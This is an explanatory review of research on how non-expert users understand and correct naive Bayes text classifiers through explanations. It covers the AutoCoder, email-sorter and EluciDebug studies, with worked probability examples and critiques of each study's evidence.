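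It's less clear how much the participants had learned. The pages they had just read contained reasons about neighbouring segments, so they could mention sequence just by remembering those reasons. The researchers did not ask them to predict a label for a new segment, although Stumpf and colleagues had set a similar task with email. The computer had no real method, so nobody could check the participants' accounts against one. The change from one participant to seven is good evidence that people notice reasons about sequence when they see them, but weaker evidence that they could use those reasons to predict what a classifier would do next.

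### Probabilities read as rules

The five participants who mentioned probabilities had learned the word more readily than they had understood the idea. Participants still expected the computer to follow fixed rules. Psychologists call this the outcome approach, in which people interpret a probability as a yes-or-no prediction. They take "70% chance of rain" to mean "it will rain", and call the forecast wrong if the day stays dry.

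One participant thought that the computer chose the label "with the strongest keyword or situation". This rule often gives the right answer, but it fails on the technician's email, where "experience" and "attached" together outweighed the stronger "server". A user who believed the rule would not understand why the email was labelled Resumes, and might respond by giving "server" even more weight.

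Reading probabilities as rules also affects how people interpret reasons against a label. If a user learns that a question mark is evidence for Seeking Information and treats this as a rule, every segment with a question mark and another label looks like an error to her, including the many where the speaker asks a rhetorical question or reads one aloud. Two-sided explanations give her more evidence to treat as rules, and so more apparent violations.

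We don't know whether this happened among the nine students. Kulesza and colleagues had changed the labels themselves, so they could have counted how many wrong labels each participant caught and how many right ones each participant wrongly changed, but they report neither figure for this study. Practice could also have accounted for any improvement, because everyone worked without explanations first and with them second. A ten-page manuscript, *End-User Debugging of Machine-Learned Programs: Toward Principles for Baring the Logic*, appears to come from the same project, since its file name includes "Autocoder" and "chi2010". It may well describe the same nine students, so it would be unsafe to count it as a second group of participants.

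The researchers used these findings to design AutoCoder, a working program that labels transcripts and explains its labels. Its explanations include absent features because participants had not realised that these could matter. They also use the word "often" to discourage people from reading each reason as a rule. For example, the absence of a question mark "often means" that a segment is Information Gained.

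## AutoCoder: which parts of an explanation users found helpful

AutoCoder labels segments of a transcript with the same four labels that the nine students had checked on paper, but this time a real classifier makes the predictions. After the user labels three segments by hand, AutoCoder predicts labels for all the others, and each label she changes becomes another training example. The classifier is a variant of naive Bayes that can also use what came just before a segment.

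Kulesza and colleagues designed AutoCoder around two habits of professional programmers, who read a program's code and run it to see its output. A trained classifier has no code for users to read, so some parts of AutoCoder show the reasons for the classifier's predictions instead, while other parts show its current predictions.

### The seven parts

Each prediction comes with a list of the features that influenced it most, which the user can expand to show all the features in order of influence. This is a why explanation, and the paper describes no list of reasons for the other labels. Separate statements cover absent features, such as a missing question mark.

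Users can add their own reasons by highlighting text. They can mark a word, a phrase or a punctuation mark, or combine words that are not next to each other, even across two neighbouring segments. An icon distinguishes the user's reasons from the classifier's, and users can delete any reason that seems wrong to them. A number beside each reason shows how many segments it could affect, and selecting the reason highlights those segments.

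The other three parts show results. A pie chart beside each segment shows the probability of each of the four labels, so slices of similar size mean the classifier is close to guessing. A black dot marks each prediction that has just changed, and fades as later changes leave that prediction unchanged.

Finally, a pair of bars compares how common each label is among the segments the user has labelled and among the predictions. The bars address class imbalance, in which a classifier trained on too many examples of one label predicts that label too often. If the user has chosen None for half of her segments and AutoCoder predicts it for nine-tenths of the rest, the bars show the difference clearly.

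The nine students had also chosen labels by elimination, but the researchers ran out of time to build this in. Users could enter a phrase as a reason for a label, but not directly as a reason against one.

### How a highlighted phrase becomes a feature

Suppose someone in a transcript asks "Does this cell add up the column?" and the next segment is "OK, it does." AutoCoder has labelled the second segment None. The user changes the label to Information Gained and highlights the question mark in the first segment and "OK" in the second. AutoCoder then creates a feature that is present only when a segment contains "OK" and the previous segment contains a question mark, and gives this feature a high weight for Information Gained.

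The new feature can give the classifier information it lacked. Naive Bayes weighs "OK" and the earlier question mark separately, although the two together may be much better evidence than either is alone.

A high weight can also make correct labels wrong. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the odds were 4 to 1 for None over Information Gained, and the new feature multiplies the odds of Information Gained by 16. The odds are now 4 to 1 for Information Gained, and the user has fixed the error. But elsewhere in the transcript, AutoCoder had correctly labelled "OK, but where's the total?", which follows a question, as Seeking Information, at odds of 8 to 1 over Information Gained. The same feature changes those odds to 2 to 1 for Information Gained.

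The count beside the reason was meant to help with this by showing the user that her reason affected other segments. She could have selected the reason to read them.

### Four versions and 74 people

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 74 students and local residents. None had experience with machine learning, and only one had labelled transcripts before. After a half-hour tutorial, each person spent half an hour on one transcript with one version of AutoCoder. They then had a short introduction to a second version and used it on a second transcript, which together took another half-hour. The researchers varied the order of versions and transcripts so that practice would not favour any of them.

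All four versions had the list of influential features, the user's own reasons, and the dots for recent changes. They differed in the other four parts.

| Version | Parts added to the basic three | What users' reasons did to the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | No significant change |
| Logic | Absence statements and segment counts | No significant change |
| Output | Pie charts and label bars | Average gain of 18% |
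| Combined | All four | No significant change |

The study varied the absence statements and counts together, and the pie charts and bars together, so it can't separate the effects within each pair. For example, a good result for the output version might be due to the pie charts, the bars or both. Every participant also had the list of influential features, so the study can't show whether a why explanation is better than no explanation.

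### What participants liked, and what they ignored

Participants liked the pie charts most. Significantly more of them rated the charts helpful than if ratings had been spread evenly across the scale. They were split on the label bars. For both the absence statements and the segment counts, significantly more participants chose "unhelpful" than an even spread would produce.

People had different complaints about the two unpopular parts. One participant called the absence statements "very confusing". People found the counts uninteresting more than confusing. Many didn't remember them or seem to care about them, and one said, "The number in the circle means nothing to me." Many participants therefore ignored the part they could have used to notice when a reason was about to make correct labels elsewhere wrong.

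The paper reports these ratings only for the four parts that differed between versions, so we don't know how helpful people found the ordinary reasons for a label or the chance to add their own. Comparing the ratings with an even spread also doesn't show whether people liked one part significantly more than another.

Kulesza and colleagues had added the absence statements because the nine students overlooked absence, but the statements did not make it clear to people. The researchers see the same difficulty in the earlier study of printed emails, but the two cases are only loosely similar, since the words that puzzled those students were in the message and counted against its folder.

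The wording may have been part of the problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 98% of Information Gained segments have no question mark, compared with 97% of None segments and 40% of Seeking Information segments. A missing question mark then multiplies the odds of Information Gained over Seeking Information by about 2.5, but it hardly helps to choose between Information Gained and None. A user who reads that the absence "often means" Information Gained, and then sees dozens of None segments without question marks, could reasonably conclude that the statement is nonsense. The why-not reason "There is no question mark, so this is probably not Seeking Information" would be more accurate and easier to check. The study tried only one wording, so its results don't show that users can't understand explanations based on a missing feature.

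Participants rarely preferred the logic version, and they reported significantly more frustration, mental demand and effort with it than with the others. They responded better when its parts were shown with the pie charts and bars. They preferred the combined version more often than the output version, although it included the two parts they had rated as unhelpful. However, each person used only two of the four versions, so these preferences partly depend on which versions they compared.

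### What happened to the classifiers

To measure performance, Kulesza and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of segments given a label that really deserve it, and recall is the share of segments deserving the label that received it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If ten segments are really Information Lost, and a classifier gives that label to eight segments but is right about four, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.4. Its F1 score for that label is 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

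The researchers scored two classifiers for each session. One learned only from the labels the participant had changed, and the other also learned from the participant's reasons. The first is a sensible baseline because most programs accept only corrected labels, and any difference between the two is due to the reasons.

With the output version, people's reasons raised the F1 score by an average of 18%. With the other three versions, the reasons made no significant difference, and many of the participants' changes did more harm than good.

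The average gain of 18% is less reliable than it looks, because individual results ranged from a loss of 33% to a gain of 204%. Since an F1 score can't exceed 1, the classifier that gained 204% must have started below 0.33, a very poor score. If the researchers divided the versions evenly, about 37 people used the output version, and that one classifier accounted for between five and six of the 18 percentage points. The paper doesn't give a median, which would show how a typical participant did.

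The statistical test also compared each version with its own baseline. The output version showed a significant gain and the basic version did not, but the difference between the two could still be due to chance. The paper reports no direct test of that difference, which is needed to support the claim that pie charts and bars made people better at correcting the classifier.

An F1 score measures the classifier's performance, so it can't show how many wrong labels participants noticed. Kulesza and colleagues don't report how many of AutoCoder's errors participants corrected, or how many correct labels they changed by mistake. They also asked participants how they believed the program made its decisions, but don't report the results. The study therefore measures how well participants corrected the classifier, but not whether they could detect or diagnose its errors.

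### Did people like the parts that helped them?

What people liked only partly matched what improved the classifier. They found the pie charts helpful, and their reasons improved the classifier in only one version, which had pie charts. The combined version had the same charts and bars, and people liked it at least as well, but their reasons brought no significant gain. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that so many parts at once may have confused people into making harmful corrections. That is plausible, and it would mean that users can't easily tell when an interface shows them too much.

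Some people may also have liked the pie charts because they helped them choose a label, not because they helped them find errors. "If I was undecided, the pie would help me decide," one participant said. Another felt they had to agree with the program. Users who know the right label can use the chart to find predictions worth checking, but nearly everyone in this study was new to labelling transcripts, and users who don't know the label can take the largest slice as the answer. If they then enter that label by hand, AutoCoder learns from its own prediction as if it were a human judgement.

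The bars had a similar side effect. One participant felt "an internal drive" to make the labels equally common, and thought this had led them to favour one answer over another. People in a transcript may seek information more or less often than they gain it, so evening out the bars can introduce errors.

The paper doesn't report whether the people who rated the pie charts highly also improved their classifiers most, so it doesn't show whether liking a part of an explanation goes with correcting more errors.

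Members of the group later tested the pie chart as a way to help users find errors (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011, *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*). Their program sorts messages by topic and directs the user to the predictions most likely to be wrong. One version ranks predictions by the classifier's uncertainty, which it shows as a pie chart. In trials without users, this ranking was the best at finding errors, even with a classifier that was right 80% of the time. It was worse than two other rankings at finding errors the classifier had made with high confidence. One of those rankings favours messages unlike the training examples, and the other favours messages with few informative words. A high-confidence error also misled one of Laksa's users.

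With real users, the approach as a whole helped people find significantly more mistakes than they found on their own. They assessed an average of 117 messages in ten minutes. The program also copied each of their judgements to similar messages, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the pie chart. But this is better evidence that showing uncertainty helps people detect errors than anything in the AutoCoder study, and the benefit doesn't depend on the user understanding any reason for a label.

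### Using the same reasons more carefully

AutoCoder's users may have given better reasons than its results suggest. If a program puts a heavy weight on whatever the user highlights, a poor choice will make its results much worse. The program could perhaps use the same advice more safely.

Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, tested this with 43 people, none of whom studied computer science or had a background in machine learning. Each had twelve minutes to read 24 messages already sorted under Computers, Things For Sale, Medicine and Outer Space, and highlight whatever would help a computer label future messages. They gave about 32 reasons each. About 60% of these were single words the classifier already used, and the rest were mostly phrases, combinations of separate words, and features involving punctuation.

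To label a new message, their method gives more influence to the training messages that most resemble it, and it uses the user's reasons to help measure that resemblance rather than simply adding weight to the highlighted words. For each topic, the program adds up the values of the words in the new message that the user linked to that topic, then subtracts the total for words linked to other topics, divided by the number of other topics. Suppose there are three other topics, and the message contains "shuttle", which the user linked to Outer Space with a value of 0.5, and "price", linked to Things For Sale with a value of 0.2. Outer Space gets 0.5 − 0.2/3, or about 0.43, and Things For Sale gets 0.2 − 0.5/3, or about 0.03. Training messages about space therefore count as closer, but the program still compares all the other words, so one bad reason is less likely to decide the label.

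With this method, the participants' reasons raised the average F1 score significantly. They also helped significantly more than they did with a rival method that, among other things, scaled up the chosen features. More participants improved the classifier and the worst losses were smaller, although some participants' reasons still lowered its score.

Participants chose features by meaning, which was a fair but not ideal guide to how informative they were. The researchers measured each feature's information gain, which is how much it reduced uncertainty about the topic. Participants' features averaged 0.035, while features a computer had picked using the whole collection averaged 0.078. The computer's top choice for Medicine was "writes", which no participant chose. AutoCoder was designed to accept both combinations of separate words, such as "cold" with "flu", and unbroken phrases, such as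 "space shuttle". The combinations were the least informative kind of feature, averaging 0.011, while the phrases averaged 0.048.

Wong and colleagues gave participants correctly labeled messages and showed them no predictions or explanations. People without training can evidently supply useful reasons under those conditions. AutoCoder's users also had to judge the labels and work out from its explanations which reasons the classifier was missing.

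## Asking an email sorter why and why not

AutoCoder's users could add or delete a reason, but the program decided how much weight a new reason got. Members of the same group had already built an email sorter that let users set the weights themselves. *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (Kulesza, Wong and colleagues, 2009) describes how users could ask why a message was going to one folder and not another, get a bar chart of words as the answer, and drag the bars until they agreed with it. The idea came from the Whyline, but the sorter had no program code to edit, so the chart had to be both the explanation and what users edited. Kulesza and colleagues reported the same study again in 2011 and added an account of what users wanted to know.

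### Nine questions

The user picked a question from a menu, and the program filled in the folder or word she had selected. A message turned red when its predicted folder changed.

| Question, with an example | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| Why will this message be filed to Personal? | Text and one bar per word |
| Why does "banking" matter to the Bankruptcy folder? | Text and the same kind of bar |
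| Why won't this message be filed to Bankruptcy? | Text, paired bars and an arrow |
| Why can't I make this message go to Systems? | Text |
| Why is this email undecided? | Text |
| Why did this message turn red? | Text |
| Why did so many messages turn red? | Text |
| Why wasn't this message affected by my recent changes? | Text |
| Why aren't all important words shown? | Text |

The researchers wrote a small grammar to generate the questions so that they wouldn't miss any. It combined question words and verbs with subjects, such as a message or a folder, and situations, such as a change of folder. The researchers then discarded combinations that were impossible or unrelated to fixing the classifier.

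They also dropped questions beginning "How can I", because the answer to "why didn't it happen?" usually contains the same information. A programmer might accept that reason, but a user who learns that "attached" is more common in Resumes than in Systems still has to work out that she could raise the word's weight for Systems, whether she should, and by how much.

### A bar for every word

The chart for "Why will this message be filed to Resumes?" had a bar for every word in the vocabulary, including words missing from the message. Each bar slid between "Required" at the top and "Forbidden" at the bottom, and its position showed the probability that a message in the folder contains the word. Each bar was half as tall as the scale, so it filled the upper half at a probability of 1, filled the lower half at 0, and was centered on the middle line at 0.5. The part above the line therefore showed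 how often messages in the folder contain the word, and the part below showed how often they lack it.

Students in the group's earlier study with printed emails had struggled with missing words, and the researchers hoped that one bar could show both presence and absence. They also had a principle that an explanation should not hide or oversimplify the classifier's reasoning, so they did not shorten the list of words.

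The labels "Required" and "Forbidden" suit ordinary words badly, however, because few words appear in more than half of the messages in any folder. In the made-up figures for the technician's email, "server" appears in 30% of Systems messages and is the strongest evidence for that folder, yet 70% of its bar would lie on the Forbidden side. The labels also sound like rules, and some of the students who checked transcripts on paper had read probabilities as rules even without these labels.

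For "Why won't this message be filed to Systems?", each word had two bars side by side, one for the folder the classifier had chosen and one for the folder the user had asked about. Above them, an arrow pointed towards the more probable folder for this message, at an angle that depended on the difference between the two probabilities.

Each bar shows the probability of a word within one folder, so a word is evidence for a folder only if its two bars differ. A word that is equally common in both folders, such as "please", has two high bars but favors neither folder. A word with bars at 5% and 1% multiplies the odds of the first folder by five, even though both bars are low. The chart for the plain "why" question had only one bar per word, so users could not compare the folders.

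The written answer to the why-not question was less accurate than the chart. In the 2009 paper, the answer is that more of the message's words are rated near Required for the chosen folder than for the other folder, and more of the missing words are rated near Forbidden. This compares counts of words, but naive Bayes multiplies their ratios. Once the sorter takes the missing word "interview" into account, it correctly puts the technician's email in Systems, but the first half of the written answer would be false because Resumes has the higher bar for two of the email's three words.

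### Correcting "please"

To illustrate a correction, Kulesza and colleagues describe a message that the sorter has put in Resumes but the user wants in Systems. She asks why it won't go to Systems. The chart shows "please" as equally important to both folders, but she rarely sees the word in messages from the Systems group, so she drags its light blue Systems bar down. A darker bar marks where it used to be.

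The program immediately recalculates the folder of every message in the inbox. It lists the new predictions beside the message headers, puts a red background behind those that have changed, and adjusts the arrow for the message on the screen. In this example, the arrow still points to Resumes.

The user's change is a reasonable description of Systems mail, but "please" can't have caused the error because its two bars were equal. The change's effect on this message depends on whether the message contains the word, which the example doesn't show.

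Suppose the technician's email has odds of 0.6 to 1 for Systems based on its three words, and "please" is at 60% in both folders. The user lowers the Systems figure to 20%. If the email contains "please", the ratio for that word falls from 1 to 0.20/0.60, or a third, and the odds of Systems fall to 0.2 to 1. The sorter then favours the wrong folder more strongly than before. If the email doesn't contain "please", the ratio for the word's absence rises from 1 to 0.80/0.40, or 2. The odds of Systems rise to 1.2 to 1, and the email moves to Systems, the correct folder.

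A user can therefore make a true statement about her mail and still shift the prediction for the message she cares about in the wrong direction. The arrow would show her that this had happened, but she would need to understand absent features to see why.

The program also used the message, labeled with the folder the user wanted, as a new training example, because a change to one word among thousands might otherwise have had no noticeable effect. This made the sorter more responsive but made cause and effect harder to follow, since a message might change folders because of the new example rather than the bar the user had moved.

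### Eleven pairs and a shared inbox

To find out where people would get stuck, the researchers recruited 22 students who used email but had no background in computer science. Each student worked with a partner they already knew, because partners have a natural reason to think aloud. After a 20-minute tutorial, each pair played co-workers at Enron who shared an email account.

The account had five folders: Bankruptcy, Enron News, Personal, Resumes and Systems. The classifier had been trained on the 20 messages in each folder, and the inbox held another 50. The pairs had five minutes to look through the folders and 40 minutes to sort the inbox, as quickly as possible but in a way that would improve later sorting. The classifier didn't learn from messages the pairs dragged into folders, so they had a reason to use the explanations instead.

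In the 2009 paper, the eleven pairs each asked the why-not question about 11 times per session on average, remarked on a wrong folder about 12 times, named a specific cause about 28 times, and changed the weight of a word about 37 times. On average, each pair cleared only about 16 of the 50 messages. They named more than two causes for every remark about a wrong folder, so the first word they blamed often can't have resolved the problem.

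Nobody can tell from this study whether the explanations helped, because it had no control group, such as pairs who sorted the same inbox without explanations, and no objective measure of success. The messages came from three Enron employees, whose own filing was a poor standard for judging students who didn't know the people or the business. The students' median rating of their own success was 3 on a five-point scale. Kulesza and colleagues call the study exploratory and don't present it as an evaluation. Controlled tests of correction came later, including one in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015).

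### Where the pairs got stuck

The researchers searched the transcripts for moments when a pair had difficulty. They adapted five kinds of obstacle from a study of novice programmers, and two of them independently coded the same full transcript, agreeing 81% of the time. Kulesza and colleagues round the shares down, so the total is slightly less than 100%.

| Obstacle | Example from the transcripts | Share of all obstacles |
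|---|---|---|
| Choosing which word or message to change | Asking what kind of words should send a message to Systems | 40% |
| Tracking the effects of a change | Making "resume" required and asking why nothing had moved | 28% |
| Having no plan for fixing the sorter | Asking whether they could just click "File It" | 14% |
| Deciding which way to move a bar, or how far | Asking whether a word was "unimportant" | 12% |
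| Being surprised by what the program showed | Asking why "web" was "more forbidden" for Systems | 3% |

Pairs met an average of 29 obstacles, nearly twice the number of messages they filed. The totals ranged from 7 to 66. Obstacles were as common at the end of a session, after 40 minutes of practice, as at the beginning.

The students found it hard to choose what to change, partly because the vocabulary was far too large to look through, even though they could sort the bars by weight or alphabetically. It contained 6,000 words, or about 16,000 according to the 2009 paper. On the questionnaire, 16 of the 22 students mentioned difficulty working out which words were important.

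One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist", and rejected each because it could also belong in another folder. They seem to have been looking for words that occur in only one folder. Naive Bayes can also use a word that occurs in several folders if it is much more common in one than in another, so this pair may have rejected some good candidates.

After having difficulty with choosing, pairs next named a specific word to change 40% of the time and had the same difficulty again 19% of the time. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that some pairs kept returning to this difficulty and became less and less able to choose. The evidence for this is thin. By a rough count from the averages in the 2009 paper, about 15% of all coded remarks were about difficulty with choosing, so 19% is only slightly more than would be expected if the remarks came in random order. However, the researchers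 counted an obstacle only once if it lasted several turns of conversation, which could hide some of the repetition.

Novice programmers in the earlier study had mostly struggled to use the parts of a programming language and to understand the results. Kulesza and colleagues suggest a good reason for the difference. A programmer chooses among a few constructs that all work differently, while the email sorter had one simple construct, the bar, repeated thousands of times.

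The researchers also concluded that pairs had no trouble understanding the bars. The 3% figure is weak support, because it counts only surprise that pairs expressed aloud. Someone who mistook two high bars for strong evidence would have been wrong without being surprised, and the study did not test whether participants could read the chart.

### Women's and men's pairs

Earlier research had found that women and men debug spreadsheets differently, so the researchers compared the six pairs of women with the five pairs of men. The women's pairs met more obstacles on average (33.3, versus 24.4 for the men's pairs), but the difference was not statistically significant. The women's pairs did have significantly more difficulty choosing what to change, with 14 such obstacles per session versus nine for the men's pairs.

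The women's pairs also studied the explanations more thoroughly. According to Kulesza and colleagues, they scrolled through the chart more than twice as often as the men's pairs and remarked on wrong folders 14.3 times per session, compared with 8.8 for the men's pairs. The men's pairs got through more messages, 19.8 compared with 13.0.

Kulesza and colleagues consider several explanations. The women began with less confidence in their ability to do the task, and pairs with less confidence met more obstacles. Women may also process information more comprehensively or take fewer risks. A user could reset a bar with one click but could not move a message again after filing it, so changing bars was less risky. The women's pairs may simply have spent more of their time improving the sorter, as the instructions asked, and so had more chances to wonder which word to change. With only eleven pairs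 and many comparisons, some of these differences may well be due to chance.

### What the pairs wanted to know

The researchers also collected the questions that participants asked as they worked. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naïve Bayes Text Classification*, a draft of the 2011 article by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, quotes some of these questions.

Of the requests for information, 42% were for concrete advice on what to change, such as which word to modify, how important to make it, and what would happen if participants tried something. The next largest group, which the program was designed to answer, was about the sorter's current logic, for example why a message had turned red or wouldn't go to Systems. Another 7% were for an overview of the mail, such as whether other folders used a particular word. Only 5% were about whether the classifier could handle things such as phrases,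 or about the effects of the pair's own earlier changes.

The most common request was therefore close to the "How can I" questions that the researchers had left out of the menu. An answer to "why not Systems?" contained the relevant weights, but the pairs wanted to be told which one or two mattered.

The written answers were little help with this. Pairs often complained that the text was the same for every message. One pair asked why a message wouldn't go to Systems and found that the answer "says the same thing about word importance". The program filled in the folder names, but the rest of the explanation was general. Kulesza and colleagues recommend phrasing it in terms of the message on the screen. For the technician's email, the text could have listed "experience" and "attached" as the words that outweighed "server".

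Participants asked for concrete advice in 71% of the cases where they had trouble choosing a word, and in 86% of those where they didn't know how to move a bar. The researchers infer that such advice could almost eliminate both obstacles. Their inference assumes the advice would be good. A program can calculate which changes would move a message to the folder the user wants, but it is much harder to calculate which of those changes would also be right for the rest of her mail.

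### How one folder absorbed the rest

Much of the trouble with tracking changes came from what the researchers call the popularity effect, in which the folder with the most filed messages dominated the predictions for the rest of the inbox. In a transcript in the draft, one participant asked, "How come everything is going to Personal?" The other answered that they had filed to Personal the last time and the system had learned from it. This explanation was plausible but gave them no way to fix the problem, and they wondered whether they would have to change every message separately.

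Pairs who worked on one folder at a time repeatedly ran into this problem. Suppose a pair starts with Systems, because words like "Windows" and "McAfee" make its messages easy to spot, and the classifier learns from 20 more of them. Systems now has 40 training messages while Bankruptcy still has 20, which alone gives Systems prior odds of 2 to 1 over Bankruptcy.

The larger folder also supplies examples of more words. Suppose "Thursday" appears in two of the 40 Systems messages, or 5%, and by chance in none of the 20 Bankruptcy messages. The classifier never uses a probability of zero, so suppose it gives the unseen word 0.5%. When a lawyer writes about a hearing on Thursday, the word multiplies the odds of Systems by ten. A second such word, together with the prior odds, brings the total to 200 to 1, which can outweigh several real signs that the message is about a bankruptcy. Statisticians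 call it overfitting when a classifier treats chance patterns in a few examples as facts about the folder.

Trying to correct errors in the smaller folder can make the problem worse, even if the user's correction is right for the message she is looking at. Say she finds a message about creditors in Systems and drags the bar for "creditor" in Bankruptcy from 30% to 95%. This roughly triples the message's odds of Bankruptcy and moves it there. But the bar also sets the probability that a Bankruptcy message lacks the word, which falls from 70% to 5%. For every message without "creditor", the odds of Bankruptcy fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. A message about a court hearing that stood at 6 to 1 for Bankruptcy over Systems drops to about 0.4 to 1 and goes to Systems.

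The user meant that "creditor" is a strong sign of bankruptcy, but she entered that nearly every Bankruptcy message contains the word. She should have lowered the word's bar in the other folders, though nothing about the label "Required" would lead her to do that.

Kulesza and colleagues report that a few changes sometimes sent dozens of messages to the wrong folder, in an inbox that began with only 50. The red headers showed users that this had happened. The program showed the number of messages beside each folder's name but had no bar for adjusting the prior odds, because the folders all started at the same size.

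More training examples for the small folders would reduce the effect, but many people's folders really are small, and email tends to arrive in bursts on a few subjects. The researchers suggest letting users specify how messages should be distributed among folders. They also point to ManiMatrix, a program in which users indicate which kinds of error matter most to them. In the 2009 paper, they also propose an "Unlearn" feature to make filing less risky. None of these had been tested with the email sorter, and the researchers describe the popularity effect as an open problem.

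### Fewer words or the whole calculation

A program could make choosing easier by showing only the few hundred words that best predict the folders. But that list is still long, and it could omit a rare word that identifies a particular message. Kulesza and colleagues therefore also consider sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much a weight would have to change to alter the result.

Based only on the three words in the technician's email, any one of three changes in Systems would make the odds equal: raising "attached" from 20% to about 33%, "experience" from 10% to about 17%, or "server" from 30% to 50%. Any larger increase would move the email to Systems. The program could offer these three changes and leave out thousands of words that make no difference, which is close to what the pairs were asking for.

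It still could not show the user which change to choose. All three changes correct this email, but they have different effects on the next job application that mentions a server. There are also infinitely many other solutions that change several weights at once. The researchers suggest using a database of common-sense knowledge to identify words related to the right folder, such as sporting terms in a message that belongs under Sports. This would work less well for folders whose meaning only the user understands, which are the ones where her help matters most.

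A shorter list also conflicts with the principle that the explanation should show the classifier's real reasoning. Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't settle how much to leave out. The pairs' difficulties strongly support a shorter list, but a list that drops the wrong words can contradict the label, as omitting "interview" from the explanation of the technician's email would. One compromise would be to show the most influential words separately and combine the rest in a single bar. The total would then be correct, but the user would have to expand the combined bar to correct an error in it.

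## EluciDebug and other tests of correcting a classifier through its reasons

The email-sorter study had no control group, but in 2015 Kulesza and colleagues ran a controlled test of a new program, EluciDebug, which explained its labels and let users change the words it based them on.

A user's correction can fix the label of the message on the screen, improve the labels of messages she has never seen, and leave her believing that the classifier has improved, whether or not it has. These outcomes often don't occur together, and the studies that followed EluciDebug differ in which of them they measured.

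### Evidence for the losing folder

EluciDebug looks like an email program with two folders, which in the main experiment were Hockey and Baseball. When the user selects a message, the program shows a cloud of the words in it that the classifier used. Words more common in Hockey are blue, and those more common in Baseball are green. Each word's size depends on the ratio between its probabilities in the two folders.

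The cloud includes evidence for the folder the classifier didn't choose, because a word's colour doesn't depend on that choice. If the classifier files a message containing "puck" under Baseball, the user sees "puck" in blue among the green words. This is a two-sided explanation and, with only two folders, also a why-not explanation.

A word appears larger in the cloud the more often it occurs in the message. If a word is twice as likely in Hockey as in Baseball and occurs three times in the message, it multiplies the odds of Hockey by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Below the cloud, a bar chart shows how many messages each folder holds. The last part of the display shows how the words and the folder sizes combine to give the classifier's certainty.

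EluciDebug avoids two difficulties from the earlier programs. It uses the multinomial version of naive Bayes, which ignores words that don't appear in a text, so the explanation doesn't have to cover them. It also starts with only the ten most informative words, because users of the email sorter had struggled to choose among thousands. In trials without users, the classifier did no better with 50 words than with ten.

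Users edit the classifier in a separate panel with a blue bar and a green bar for every word it uses. They can drag a bar up or down, delete a word or add one. As they type a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it. Arrows mark every number that has just risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages whose label has changed. Users can reverse any number of edits with an undo button.

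### What a dragged bar does

The classifier estimates how likely a word is in a folder by counting:

probability of a word = (its count in the folder + its virtual count) ÷ (all counts + all virtual counts)

The virtual count is normally 1 for every word, which keeps a word that has never appeared in a folder from having a probability of zero. EluciDebug also uses this count for the user's edits, so dragging a bar up adds virtual occurrences of that word.

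Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier's ten words occur 40 times in the Hockey messages and 40 times in the Baseball messages. Adding one virtual occurrence of each word brings each total to 50. "Puck" occurs four times in Hockey and never in Baseball, so its probabilities are 5/50 and 1/50, and it multiplies the odds of Hockey by five. A user who thinks the word should have more influence drags its Hockey bar up, which raises its virtual count there from 1 to 11. Its probability in Hockey becomes 15/60, or 25%, and the word now multiplies the odds of Hockey by 12.5.

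The edit also affects messages that don't mention a puck. The Hockey total has grown from 50 to 60, so each of the other nine words is five-sixths as likely in Hockey as before. If a message contains three of those words and its odds were 1.5 to 1 for Hockey, they drop to about 0.87 to 1 and the classifier moves the message to Baseball. This side effect is much milder than the one from raising a bar in the email sorter, but it can still cause an error in a message the user never looked at.

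Users can generalise too far from a single observation, which researchers call a local decision pitfall. *Orbit* (2024), a paper on tools for designing ranking systems, addresses this by showing results for individual examples alongside results for the whole collection. Similarly, EluciDebug's arrows show changes in each folder's totals.

EluciDebug keeps the virtual count in proportion to the real one, because a user's edit would otherwise matter less as the classifier learned from more messages. If the user labels more Hockey messages and the count for "puck" rises from four to eight, its virtual count rises from 11 to 22. This preserves the user's judgement, but it also means that new messages won't gradually weaken a bad edit.

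### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The classifier began with five messages in each folder, and another 1,185 were unsorted. Participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could improve the classifier only by labelling messages.

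| Average per participant | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | Not possible |
| Words removed | 8.2 | Not possible |
| Word weights adjusted | 18.3 | Not possible |
| F1 score with selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

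According to the paper's abstract, EluciDebug's users corrected mistakes "up to twice as efficiently". To measure efficiency, the researchers divided the rise in each participant's F1 score by the number of actions, counting each label and each change to a word as one action. EluciDebug's users gained 0.34 percentage points per action, and the labelling group gained 0.16. The final F1 scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.77, because the labelling group took many more actions in the same half-hour.

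Even that comparison is somewhat unequal. The program limited the labelling group's classifiers to ten words, while those of EluciDebug's users ended with about 36 on average. Most text classifiers use every word they have seen, so the researchers also trained classifiers that way after the experiment. The labelling group then scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87.

An ordinary classifier scored 0.87 when trained on only the 47 labels that EluciDebug's users had given, without their word edits. The classifiers that people had edited by hand did about as well, scoring 0.85. Word editing therefore made up for a restriction on the classifier's vocabulary that a designer could have removed. It would be more useful where there are few messages to label, as Kulesza and colleagues argue.

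Explanations may still have helped people decide which messages to label. When the researchers compared the two groups after the same number of actions, the labelling group never did better, even when the classifiers used every word. But we can't tell from the study whether the explanations influenced which messages people chose to label.

### What "52% better understanding" means

The abstract also claims that EluciDebug increased users' understanding by 52%, based on scores of 15.8 versus 10.4 points on a written test. The researchers gave participants three short messages about swimming and tennis and told them the software had learned only from these. Participants then had to say how it would label twelve new messages and why, but they earned points only for their reasons.

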